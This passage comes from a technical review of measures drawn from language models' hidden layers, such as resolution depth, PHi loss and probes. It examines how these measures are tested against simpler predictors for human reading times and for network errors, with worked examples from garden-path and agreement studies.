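Change of mind is 0 in both the first and last rows, although the model gets the first question right and the last one wrong. A low value therefore means that the model didn't waver from its answer, which may be wrong.

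Hu and colleagues tested the measures on 18 language models. For capitals, they compared 42 countries and US states whose most populous city is not the capital with 20, such as France, where they expected no other city to be a tempting answer. In this task and one about classifying animals, both measures were generally higher when a tempting wrong answer was available. Change of mind did not follow this pattern in two tasks that required more reasoning. On the 42 harder places, OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, first favoured the tempting city and then the capital, while GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout.

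Computing these two measures requires the correct answer, so a system that has to flag errors in advance can't use them. $\Delta_L$ alone already shows whether the model ends up favouring the wrong option. The measures can still help a researcher study errors after the fact.

Some related measures can be computed without knowing the correct answer. *Prediction depth*, as Riccio and Maturo describe it, is the earliest layer from which the most probable token stays the same through to the final output. Hu and colleagues also add up the entropy across layers and record the layer at which it falls most sharply.

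Riccio and Maturo's own measure, *resolution depth*, applies to every word of a text. They compute the word's surprisal at each layer, from the states at the position just before the word, and call the results $s_0, \dots, s_L$, where $s_0$ comes from the input to the first layer. Resolution depth is the average location of the changes in surprisal, weighted by their size:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,\lvert s_i - s_{i-1}\rvert}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lvert s_i - s_{i-1}\rvert}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac{1}{2}}{L}$$

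The term $v_i$ is the midpoint between two neighbouring layers, on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top. For example, two words in a four-layer network might both end with a surprisal of 2.

| | $s_0$ to $s_4$ | Changes | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves early | 10, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| Resolves late | 10, 10, 9, 6, 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0.72 |

A high value means that the prediction was still changing near the top of the network. In ten models from three families, words that resolved late tended to be shorter and more common than equally surprising words that resolved early. Riccio and Maturo suggest that the nearby context allows several options for the late words, and the wider context determines which one fits.

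Resolution depth describes only where the changes happen. A word whose surprisal falls from 2.1 to 2.0 gets the same $D$ as a word whose surprisal falls from 10 to 2 at the same layer. Rises count as much as falls, so $D$ doesn't distinguish a word whose surprisal rises in the late layers from one that the model resolves late. Riccio and Maturo therefore enter the final surprisal and the total amount of change as separate predictors.

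Riccio and Maturo chose an average over a simpler cut-off, the point at which a word had completed 90 per cent of its total change. The cut-off didn't discriminate well between words because it fell in the top fifth of the network for 60 to 89 per cent of them, depending on the model.

### How predictable the next hidden state is

Herrmann and colleagues wanted a measure that would be low for random text, where surprisal is high, and also low for text that the model knows by heart. Their idea is to measure how well a model can predict its own future hidden states. They insert an extra component, the *PHi layer* (short for "prediction of hidden states"), between the lower and upper layers of a network. It works in three steps at each token:

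1. An encoder compresses the hidden state $h_t$ into a noisy code $z_t$, described by a normal distribution $q(z_t \mid h_t)$.
2. A small predictor, which has access only to earlier codes, gives its own distribution for the new code, $p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$.
3. A decoder turns the code back into a hidden state and passes it to the upper layers.

The *PHi loss* is the gap between the two distributions:

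$$L_{\text{PHi}}(t) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 when they match. For two normal distributions that each have a variance of 1, it is half the squared difference between their means, so means of 3 and 1 give a divergence of 2.

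Training favors codes that carry enough information for the upper layers to predict the next token but are otherwise as easy to predict as possible. Encoding information that won't help with later tokens would only make the codes harder to predict, so a random sequence should have a low PHi loss. A high value means that the network has just added information to its hidden state that helps with later predictions and that the earlier codes didn't reveal.

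Herrmann and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, training only the PHi layer. When they placed it after one of layers 18 to 24, the PHi loss was higher for recently published literature and private Python code than for shuffled words, well-known software licences and trivial lists such as multiplication tables. Average surprisal did not separate the two groups.

The result depends on where the PHi layer is placed. When it was among the lower layers, the PHi loss fell very low but the model's predictions got much worse, because the bottleneck blocked information that the upper layers needed. Herrmann and colleagues had no theory for choosing the position. Another problem is that the PHi loss rises when a random sequence appears twice. Copying takes no interesting computation, but the model has to store the first copy to predict the second.

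A follow-up by Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), *Multiple Token Divergence*, describes the PHi layer as invasive, unstable to train and sensitive to where it is placed. It replaces the measure with one based on the model's output. A small extra module, often a single layer, also predicts the next token, but without access to the full model's latest computation. The *multiple token divergence* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. A high value means the small module did not reproduce what the full model computed.

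The new measure can also be misleadingly high. Suppose a model reads sequences that are either completely random or one token repeated. The model needs only one bit of information to tell which kind it is reading, but learning that bit changes its prediction from a flat distribution over the whole vocabulary to near certainty about one token, so the divergence can be very large. Giving the small module access to the latest token removes much of this effect.

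Both measures are meant to show how much computation a model is doing, but neither has a fixed relation to errors. On maths solutions that the models wrote themselves, correct answers went with high PHi loss in Llama 3.2 3B but with low multiple token divergence in Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. Since both the measure and the model differ, either could explain the reversal. *Multiple Token Divergence* suggests that some models tend to oversimplify their reasoning and others to overcomplicate it.

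### A state machine from a recurrent network

In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) turn a trained recurrent network into a finite-state machine, a system with a limited number of states and transitions between them. They run the network on all its training inputs and record the hidden-state vector after every step. They then use the K-means algorithm to group these vectors into a chosen number of clusters, so that vectors lie close to the centre of their cluster. Each cluster becomes one state of the machine, and the network's progress through an input becomes a sequence of states such as A, C, C, B.

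Golshanrad and Faghih compute six features from this sequence:

- the number of transitions that never occurred in the training data
- the number of states that lie outside the training clusters
- among the training inputs that ended in the same cluster, the share with the same predicted label
- the number of training inputs with that label that ended there
- the trace probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all the transitions
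- the mean of those probabilities

The probability of a transition from A to C is the share of all training transitions out of A that led to C. If an input makes three transitions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its trace probability is their product, 0.02, and their mean is 0.33. If the last transition never occurred in training, the trace probability drops to 0, while the mean only falls to 0.3. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no rules, uses the six features to predict errors.

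New transitions and a low trace probability mean that the network took an unusual route, but it can still answer correctly on an unusual route or make an error on a familiar one. The trace probability also shrinks with every extra step, so on inputs of varying length it would partly measure length. Golshanrad and Faghih avoided this because their inputs, images of digits and one-second sound recordings, all had the same number of steps within each dataset. The third and fourth features require the network's predicted label, so they are only available after it has answered.

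### The whole vector

A probe on the end-of-prompt state learns weights that define a direction in the space of possible states. The further a state lies in that direction, the higher the predicted chance of success. The probe has no built-in measure of what makes a question hard, so a high score means only that the state resembles those that came before correct answers in the training data.

This flexibility lets a probe use patterns that nobody has thought to measure, but also patterns that arose by chance. With 768 weights, a linear probe can fit the labels of 768 questions perfectly even if the labels are random, provided that no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others. A predictor based on displacement alone has one weight and can't do that. Riccio and Maturo cite a warning from Lin and colleagues that vectors from larger models predict human reading better largely because they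 have more dimensions, and that untrained networks of the same size achieve much of the same fit.

Even a single number can be fitted to the data through the choice of how to compute it. Barenholtz tried two layers, windows of three, five and seven words, and both straight and curved lines, which gives twelve versions of extrapolation error to choose from. Choosing among them still fits the data far less closely than a probe with hundreds of weights can.

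Adding one of these single numbers to a linear probe's input can improve its forecast, even when the probe already receives the full vector. A linear probe can only multiply and add, whereas entropy involves logarithms and distances involve squares. Displacement and extrapolation error also depend on earlier states, which a probe on the end-of-prompt state doesn't receive.

Researchers know how displacement is calculated but need to test whether large moves are related to errors. A probe is trained to predict errors, so they need to find out instead what its learned direction responds to, for example by testing it on questions of equal length or on a topic missing from its training data.

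## How psycholinguists test an internal measure against simpler predictors

People take longer to read words that a language model gives a low probability. But those words also tend to be long and rare, which itself slows reading. Psycholinguists therefore use nested comparisons to test whether a quantity computed from a network predicts anything about reading times that word length and frequency don't. The method works just as well when the outcome is a network's error instead of a reading time.

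### Fitting the same regression twice

In a self-paced reading experiment, people press a key to reveal each new word, and a computer records the time between presses. In an eye-tracking experiment, a camera records how long their eyes rest on each word. Readers often slow down on the word after a difficult one, an effect called *spillover*, so the baseline has to include earlier words too. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) uses eight baseline predictors: the length and frequency of the current word and of the two before it, and the surprisal of those two earlier words.

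With only one earlier word, to keep it short, the regression for reader $r$ at word $t$ looks like this:

$$\log T_{r,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{len}_t + \beta_2\,\text{freq}_t + \beta_3\,\text{len}_{t-1} + \beta_4\,\text{freq}_{t-1} + \beta_5\,s_{t-1} + \gamma\,m_t + u_r + v_t + \varepsilon_{r,t}$$

$T$ is the reading time, $s$ is surprisal, $m$ is the new measure and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains unexplained. Researchers fit the regression with and without the term $\gamma m_t$. The smaller regression is "nested" in the larger one because it is the special case in which $\gamma$ is zero.

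The terms $u_r$ and $v_t$ are *random effects*, which account for readers who are slow in general and words that are read slowly for reasons the equation doesn't include. The word term matters more here because $m$ has only one value for each word, so 180 people reading the same word don't supply 180 independent pieces of evidence about $m$. A regression without $v_t$ counts them as independent and makes the result look too certain.

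Researchers compare the two fits by their *log-likelihood*. For every reading time, they take the logarithm of the probability density that the fitted regression gave to the time actually observed, and add these up. With normally distributed errors and no random effects, the gain over $n$ reading times is

$$\Delta LL = \frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance that the smaller regression leaves unexplained and $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance that the larger one does. The unit is the nat, and gains per word are so small that papers give them in millinats, or thousandths of a nat.

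Here is an invented experiment with 2,000 reading times. Each row is compared with the one above it.

| Regression | Unexplained variance | Gain in log-likelihood | χ² | Improvement in AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.04000 | | | |
| Baseline and surprisal | 0.03960 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 18.1 |
| Baseline, surprisal and displacement | 0.03955 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The *likelihood-ratio test* doubles the gain in log-likelihood to get χ². If the added measure were useless, χ² would exceed 3.84 in 5 per cent of experiments. Surprisal easily exceeds this threshold, but displacement does not.

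The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) charges for each of a regression's $k$ coefficients, and lower values are better:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2LL$$

A new coefficient therefore has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 nat to improve the AIC. This penalty is needed because an extra coefficient can never worsen the fit on the data used to estimate it. Even a useless coefficient fits some noise, which raises the log-likelihood of that data by half a nat on average and lowers the log-likelihood of new data of the same size by about half a nat. The 1-nat penalty corrects for the difference. A stricter alternative, the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), replaces the 2 in front of $k$ with $\ln n$, which is 7.6 in this example. Displacement would improve the AIC slightly and make the BIC clearly worse.

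Software often fits regressions with random effects by restricted maximum likelihood, but the resulting likelihoods can't be compared between regressions with different predictors. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) therefore use ordinary maximum likelihood in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*.

The most direct check is to fit both regressions on some of the texts and compute the gain on the others. Each text has to stay whole, because neighbouring words resemble each other. Useless coefficients tend to make predictions on held-out text worse. Riccio and Maturo add two coefficients, the resolution depth of the current word and that of the word before. If they carry no information, the expected gain is about $-1/n$ nats per word, or −0.58 millinats for one of their corpora, which has 1,732 usable words. The typical gain there was −0.55 millinats, and it was −0.50 when they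 shuffled the order of the layers before computing the measure. A negative gain like this means that the corpus is too small to show whether the measure helps, not that the measure is misleading.

### Predictors that overlap

Suppose reading time has a correlation of 0.5 with a word's rarity and also 0.5 with its surprisal. Each then explains 25 per cent of the variance by itself. How much they explain together depends on their correlation with each other, $r_{12}$:

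$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

If rarity and surprisal are uncorrelated, the total is 50 per cent. If their correlation is 0.8, the total is 27.8 per cent, so surprisal adds 2.8 points to the 25 that rarity explains alone, and vice versa. The remaining 22.2 points are shared. In a nested comparison, they all count towards whichever predictor is already in the baseline. This protects against false claims for the new measure, but it doesn't show that rarity, rather than surprisal, slows readers down. Overlap also makes the separate coefficients less certain. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of each estimate is 2.8 times what it would be without overlap.

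Residualising surprisal means predicting it from rarity with a linear regression and replacing it with the part that rarity doesn't explain. If rarity is still in the final regression, this changes neither the gain nor the coefficient for surprisal. It changes only the coefficient for rarity. In the example, with all variables standardised, that coefficient rises from 0.28 to 0.5 because rarity is now credited with all the variation that both predictors explain. Residualising matters only when the baseline predictor is absent from the final model, as when researchers remove prompt length from hidden states before training a probe.

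Some researchers residualise the outcome instead. Hayakawa and Saggion predict gaze durations from word length and frequency, then correlate surprisal with the residuals. This tends to understate the relationship, because surprisal still contains variation that length and frequency explain. In the example above, this method would give a correlation of 0.12, while removing rarity from both variables would give 0.19.

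A linear baseline can also be too weak. If reading time rises steeply for the longest words, a straight line misses part of the effect, and any measure that correlates with length can account for the rest. Riccio and Maturo tested this by adding the squares and cubes of length and frequency to the baseline, among other controls, and the gain they measured fell from 0.26 to 0.22 millinats per word.

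### Changes in the hidden state from word to word

Barenholtz used nested comparisons to test trajectory extrapolation error, the distance between a hidden state and the point predicted by extending a line through the previous three states. The baseline contained word length, frequency, position and the previous reading time. Barenholtz then added surprisal, followed by extrapolation error.

Some of the data came from *garden-path sentences*, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". More than 2,000 people had read 24 such items. Surprisal didn't improve the fit (χ² = 0.14), but extrapolation error improved the AIC by 10.7.

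That result depends heavily on how the measure is computed. Barenholtz chose the three-word window as the most consistent, but on these sentences a five-word window at the same layer gave no improvement, and a seven-word window gave an improvement of 31.4. A few influential items can easily produce erratic differences like these. Adding a random effect for each item also weakened the result. Barenholtz points out that the measure varies mostly between items, so this correction may remove real effects along with spurious ones.

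Natural Stories, a corpus of ten stories read by 181 people, is a better test because it has thousands of different words. Surprisal and extrapolation error have a correlation of only 0.044. To separate their effects, Barenholtz divided the words into thirds on each measure and compared average reading times with those for words low on both.

| | Low extrapolation error | High extrapolation error |
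|---|---|---|
| Low surprisal | baseline | about 0.8% slower |
| High surprisal | about 4% slower | about 5% slower |

The two effects are additive. These averages don't control for length or frequency. In the regression that does, extrapolation error from the small GPT-2 improved the AIC by only 2.5, over 845,479 readings. With that many readings, BIC's penalty for each added coefficient is 13.6, so by that criterion the measure would not be worth including. Two Pythia models gave larger improvements, 67.0 and 13.3, on a subsample of 100 readers. Barenholtz reports that the effect in this corpus remains when the regression includes random effects for both readers and items.

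Another regression included displacement, to check whether extrapolation error only reflects large changes in the hidden state. Both measures contributed. An increase of one standard deviation in displacement went with 0.8 per cent faster reading, and the same increase in extrapolation error went with 0.1 per cent slower reading. Barenholtz concludes that a large change helps readers if it continues the path and slows them down if it departs from it. This explanation applies only to GPT-2, because in Pythia the two effects have the same sign.

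Changes in a hidden layer have a longer history in research on the *N400*, a dip in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word. It is larger for words that don't fit the context. Rabovsky and Hansen, in *Modelling the N400 brain potential as change in a probabilistic representation*, proposed that it reflects how much a word changes the reader's estimate of what the sentence means. They modelled this with a network whose hidden layer represents the event described so far. Their *semantic update* adds up the absolute change in every hidden unit $a_i$:

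$$SU_t = \sum_i \lvert a_i(t) - a_i(t-1)\rvert$$

This is displacement with a different way of measuring distance. The original model could handle only very simple sentences. *Meaning in brains and machines* uses a large language model to extend the idea to natural sentences and finds that the model's internal updates partially reflect the N400.

In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov and colleagues (2024) found that, of the predictors they compared, surprisal from GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, best explained the N400. They argue that the apparently separate effects of plausibility and similarity of meaning are due to how predictable a word is. If so, a separate update of meaning would explain little. But when researchers enter semantic update and surprisal into the same regression for ordinary texts, each accounts for part of the N400.

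### Following a word through the layers

Surprisal normally comes from a model's last layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues used the logit lens to compute it at every layer of 30 language models, then tested each version against their baseline. For self-paced reading of Natural Stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved on the baseline by 9.9 millinats on average, and surprisal from the last fifth by only 2.7. Late layers did better in the Maze task, in which people choose the plausible next word from two options, with an improvement of 23.8 compared with 1.2 for early layers. Late layers also tended to predict the N400 better, although not in every dataset.

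Part of the early layers' advantage might come from a surface feature, the counts of two-word sequences, rather than from the network's use of context. Kuribayashi and colleagues show that the earlier the layer, the more closely its surprisal follows that of a simple model that predicts each word from only the previous one, but their baseline doesn't include that model. They also chose the best layer using the same data they used to measure its gain.

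Hayakawa and Saggion avoided this by choosing the layer on eleven texts and testing it on a twelfth. They compared second-language readers of English who had large vocabularies with those who had small ones. With 12 models and two groups of readers, there were 24 comparisons. The chosen layer beat the final layer in 21 of them and the surface baseline in all 24. But the improvements were tiny. For readers with small vocabularies, the surface baseline's predictions were off by about 9.0 per cent on average, and the best layer of the best model reduced the error to 8.7 per cent.

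Riccio and Maturo tested resolution depth against the hardest baseline of these studies. The baseline included length, frequency, two-word predictability, final-layer surprisal and entropy, the total change in surprisal across layers, and surprisal from the best earlier layer, reselected within each training set. They tested ten models on eight corpora with 81,957 usable words. Resolution depth added 0.26 millinats per word to the held-out log-likelihood, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.40. People read words that resolved late more slowly, and the next word more slowly still. For comparison, final-layer surprisal of the current and previous word added 12.05 millinats to the surface baseline.

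Two controls support the result. Shuffling the layers reduced the gain to −0.02, as expected if the measure depends on where in the network the change happens. In four untrained networks with the same design and tokens as trained ones, the gain was −0.03, compared with 0.22 for trained models using the same lens.

The gain is much less certain for a new collection of texts. When Riccio and Maturo treated their corpora as a sample from all possible ones, the average gain was 0.07 millinats and compatible with zero (p = 0.37). Most of the gain came from two corpora, and the other six together gave 0.06. The evidence from the comparison with shuffled layers is stronger, since both versions have to estimate the same number of coefficients. The real order predicted better than the shuffled one by 0.23 on average (p = 0.016). Resolution depth probably carries some information about reading, but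 too little to improve predictions in every corpus.

Hu and colleagues came closest to predicting errors, although they studied errors made by people rather than by a network. They tested two vision models as well as the 18 language models, and they had human data for five of their six domains. In one experiment, 56 people typed the capitals of the places, such as Illinois, where a wrong answer is tempting. In others, people chose between two capitals, sorted animals into categories, judged whether arguments were valid, or identified distorted images. The outcomes included accuracy, response time, backspace use and mouse movements.

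For the text tasks, Hu and colleagues used a baseline regression with four quantities from the model's final layer and all their interactions. The quantities were the entropy, the rank and log probability of the correct answer, and its lead over the wrong one. They then added one measure of how the prediction developed across layers, such as time to decision or change of mind. They compared the regressions with and without this measure using the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one than under the other. Many of the measures improved the prediction of human accuracy and effort, but others explained almost nothing. In the text tasks, measures of the model's confidence explained accuracy better than effort, while measures of its uncertainty did the reverse.

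This shows that the layers add predictive information beyond the model's output. The baseline contains no surface features, so the result doesn't show whether the layers add anything beyond the text, and it can't rule out that people and models both struggle with places that are rarely mentioned. The baseline also has a random effect for participants but none for items, and there were only 42 capitals.

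### Sentences that readers have to reread

A nested comparison can show that a measure improves predictions without showing that it explains the size of an effect. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether surprisal explains the size of garden-path effects. They recorded the eye movements of 368 people and computed surprisal in 409 ways, from transformers, recurrent networks and models with limited memory. They fitted regressions only on ordinary sentences from news and novels, then used them to predict how much longer people would spend on garden-path sentences than on unambiguous versions of the same sentences. If surprisal fully explains the difficulty, each bit should add the same number of milliseconds in garden-path sentences as in ordinary ones.

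The table gives the extra reading difficulty at the word that reveals the correct structure and at the next word, averaged over three types of garden-path sentence. Go-past time here covers trials in which the reader looked back, and includes all the time until the eyes moved past the word.

| | Revealing word: readers | Closest prediction | Next word: readers | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
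| Reading time when the eyes move on | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in looking back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Go-past time after looking back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicts the slowdown about correctly when readers keep moving forward, but underestimates it by a factor of 10 to 20 when they reread. No reasonable slope, in milliseconds per bit, could close the gap. Even at a generous 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the word that reveals the correct reading would have to be about 34 bits more surprising in the ambiguous sentence than in the unambiguous one, and the highest surprisal of any word in that model was 25 bits.

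Fitting a curve instead of a straight line between surprisal and reading time doesn't help either. Timkey and colleagues matched garden-path words with ordinary words of the same surprisal. At 12 to 15 bits, go-past time was 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden paths. Any function of surprisal alone predicts the same time for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. They infer that readers need extra time to detect and repair a mistaken structure.

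Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, propose a way to measure that cost. They trained a parser that gives a probability to every possible grammatical structure $Y$ of a sentence while the remaining words are hidden. Let $q$ be its distribution before the next word and $p$ its distribution afterwards. The *syntactic belief update* is the Rényi divergence between them:

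$$D_\alpha(p\,\Vert\,q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log\sum_Y p(Y)\left(\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Higher values of $\alpha$ give more weight to the most probable structures. Suppose only two structures are possible, and a word changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.05 and 0.95. The update is 2.9 bits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 3.2 bits with $\alpha$ = 2. A word can be surprising without causing such an update. "The dog chased the table" ends in an unexpected word, but it has the same structure as "The dog chased the cat".

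Zhou and colleagues tested syntactic belief update on self-paced reading of the same three types of garden path. It was the only one of their measures to put the types in the right order of difficulty, and it did so even when they fitted the regression only on ordinary sentences. Surprisal from a language model predicted that the hardest type would be about as easy as the easiest. But syntactic belief update still underestimated the slowdown, and within each type it was no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences were harder. The choice of grammar also matters. Zhou and colleagues say that the measure often failed to match the human pattern when they used a more common way of drawing the structures.

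The self-paced reading data can't show whether syntactic belief update explains what surprisal leaves out in the eye-tracking study. People can't look back at earlier words in self-paced reading, so the experiment doesn't separate rereading from slow forward reading.

### From readers to networks

To use the same design for network errors, one replaces reading time with the chance $p_i$ that the network answers question $i$ correctly, and linear regression with logistic regression:

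$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{len}_i + \beta_2\,\text{freq}_i + \gamma\,m_i$$

The log-likelihood is now the sum of the log probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes, which are right or wrong answers. Its average gain on held-out data estimates how much usable information, in the sense of Xu and colleagues, the measure adds to the baseline. Questions written from the same template all belong in either the training data or the test data, as do passages from the same text. Shuffled layers and untrained networks are still good controls.

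A probe needs more care than a single measure because it has many weights. By the rule of half a nat per useless coefficient, fitting 4,096 weights to 3,000 questions would lose 0.68 nats per question, about as much as predicting a coin toss perfectly would gain. The rule isn't accurate for so many weights, but it shows why a likelihood-ratio test on the training questions would be worthless. A safer method is to train the probe on some questions, reduce its output to one score, and enter that score as $m_i$ in a regression on other questions.

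All these studies use a network to measure how difficult a text is for people, so their findings don't transfer to the network's own errors. A word that slows people down may cause the network no trouble. Timkey and colleagues found that larger models with more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects and so matched human readers less well, although such models are generally better at predicting the next word. Even Hu and colleagues' result on human accuracy is about which questions people get wrong, and a network can fail on entirely different ones.

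Reading experiments also provide an outcome for every word, so researchers can match each change in the hidden state to a delay at that word or the next. A network that answers a question provides only one outcome for the whole input, so to find the word where an error begins, researchers need a task where they know what the hidden state should contain after each word.

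## Recurrent networks: finding the word at which an error begins

In tasks such as bracketed sums and verb agreement, a researcher can work out what the network needs to remember after each symbol or word and check whether its hidden state contains it. Most of this research dates from 2017 to 2019, when recurrent networks were the usual choice for language. Transformers have since replaced them in large language models, so these studies are dated, but they follow the network's state at each step more closely than most later work. Two newer studies, from 2024 and 2026, use recurrent networks on images, speech and music.

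### Two ways to calculate a sum

Hupkes and colleagues described two procedures for calculating a bracketed sum one symbol at a time. The *cumulative strategy* keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. A minus sign in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside it, so this strategy also has to store the sign that applied when each bracket opened. The *recursive strategy* calculates each bracket separately. It stores the result so far and the current sign when a bracket opens, then starts again from zero. It combines the stored result with the new one when the bracket closes.

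The table shows each step of both strategies for (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)), which equals 12. "Sign" is the sign that would apply to a number if it came next, and stored items are listed from oldest to newest.

| Symbol | Cumulative: total | Sign | Stored signs | Recursive: result | Sign | Stored results and signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | 0 + |
| 8 | 8 | + | + | 8 | + | 0 + |
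| − | 8 | − | + | 8 | − | 0 + |
| ( | 8 | − | +, − | 0 | + | 0 +, 8 − |
| ( | 8 | − | +, −, − | 0 | + | 0 +, 8 −, 0 + |
| 5 | 3 | − | +, −, − | 5 | + | 0 +, 8 −, 0 + |
| − | 3 | + | +, −, − | 5 | − | 0 +, 8 −, 0 + |
| 7 | 10 | + | +, −, − | −2 | − | 0 +, 8 −, 0 + |
| ) | 10 | − | +, − | −2 | + | 0 +, 8 − |
| − | 10 | + | +, − | −2 | − | 0 +, 8 − |
| 2 | 12 | + | +, − | −4 | − | 0 +, 8 − |
| ) | 12 | − | + | 12 | − | 0 + |
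| ) | 12 | + | none | 12 | + | none |

After the 7, the cumulative strategy needs a total of 10. The recursive strategy needs −2 and must also store the 8 from the start of the expression.

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 *gated recurrent units* (GRUs), which calculate at each step how much of each number in the previous state to keep. The training sums contained up to seven numbers, and the test sums up to nine. They then trained linear probes on the best GRU's hidden state after each symbol to predict the result that each strategy would need at that point. Across 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative totals and 0.52 with the recursive results. Another probe identified the cumulative strategy's current sign with 93 per cent accuracy on sums of that length.

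Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy. The match isn't exact because the probe's output drifted with every symbol, whereas the true total changes only when a number arrives.

The two strategies should also produce different errors if the network's memory is noisy. In a fully right-branching sum such as (5 − (7 − (2 − 3))), the recursive strategy has to store the 5 and the 7 until the brackets close. In a fully left-branching sum such as (((5 − 7) − 2) − 3), it stores only zeros. The recursive strategy should therefore make more errors on right-branching sums. The cumulative strategy uses its stored signs only when another number follows a closing bracket. This never happens in right-branching sums, so they should strain its memory less than left-branching sums do.

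In fact, the GRU did much worse on right-branching sums. The cumulative probe was also inaccurate on them, although it did very well on left-branching ones. Hupkes and colleagues don't explain this mismatch. One possible reason is that a network can get left-branching sums right by ignoring the brackets and working from left to right. In a right-branching sum, every minus sign reverses the signs of all the numbers after the next one.

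If so, the direction of branching, a surface feature visible in the brackets, would predict many of the GRU's errors. Hupkes and colleagues didn't test whether their probes predict errors better than this feature does.

Their method could still show where a particular calculation goes wrong. Suppose that in the example above, the probe's output is close to 10 before the 2 and close to 8 after it. The network has then subtracted the 2 instead of adding it, probably because it lost track of the sign. Hupkes and colleagues plotted the probe's output for two sums, but to compare the strategies, not to trace errors. The last symbol doesn't help locate the error, because the total at that point is the network's answer, and a mismatch there shows only that the answer is wrong.

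### Agreement, one word at a time

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) looked for where agreement errors begin in a language model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. The model is a *long short-term memory network* (LSTM) with two layers of 650 units each. An LSTM has a memory cell alongside its hidden state, and *gates* with values between 0 and 1 that control what it writes to the cell, keeps in it and passes on.

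Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to predict from the language model's activations after each word whether the main verb was singular or plural. They then tested the probes on two groups of 50 to 100 sentences. The model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in the first group, and a lower probability in the second. The subject and verb were the same distance apart in both groups, and the attractor (the intervening noun that differs in number from the subject) was in the same position, so neither feature can explain a difference between the groups.

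| Activations given to the probe | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, hidden state | 74% | 57% |
| First layer, memory cell | 76% | 58% |
| Second layer, hidden state | 90% | 62% |
| Second layer, memory cell | 91% | 65% |

These are averages over all the words of a sentence, and guessing would give 50 per cent. In both groups, accuracy was highest around the subject and the verb. The gap between the groups widened at the attractor.

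Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each word position. In these sentences, the attractor came three words after the subject and the verb six. When the model was right, the attractor only slightly reduced the probes' accuracy. When the model was wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, and their accuracy fell below chance after the attractor.

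The paper interprets the result after the attractor as a complete loss of information about number. But a probe that chooses between singular and plural and is wrong more than half the time is usually detecting the opposite number, in this case probably the attractor's.

Low accuracy just before the verb is partly expected, because the language model computes the probabilities of the two verb forms from its second layer. When it gives the wrong form the higher probability, something in that layer must favour the wrong number. The lower accuracy at the subject is more informative because it occurs several words before any attractor appears. It suggests that some of these errors begin when the network encodes the subject poorly.

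With the second layer's hidden state, the probe is correct at an average word in 90 per cent of the model's successes and 62 per cent of its failures. An error forecast based only on whether the probe was correct would therefore have an AUROC of roughly (1 + 0.90 − 0.62)/2 = 0.64. It would also need the subject's number in advance, which a parser might supply. Giulianelli and colleagues didn't build such a forecast or compare one with surface features.

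### Correcting the state during reading

Giulianelli and colleagues then tested whether a better encoding of the subject would prevent errors. They paused the network after the subject and calculated the error $E$ of a probe's prediction, given the correct number. They then changed the activations $h$ slightly in the direction that reduced this error:

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

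They did this for the hidden state and memory cell of both layers, then let the network read the rest of the sentence normally. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher log probability (−5.70) than the correct "suggests" (−5.75). After the correction, "suggests" was clearly ahead, at −5.69 to −6.44. The log probabilities of the words in between hardly changed.

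On the 41 original test sentences, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent, or three more correct answers. On 369 nonsense versions, which replaced the words with random ones of the same grammatical type, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent, a net gain of 18 correct answers. Giulianelli and colleagues call this a large increase, but the nonsense versions are better evidence for it because the original test set is so small.

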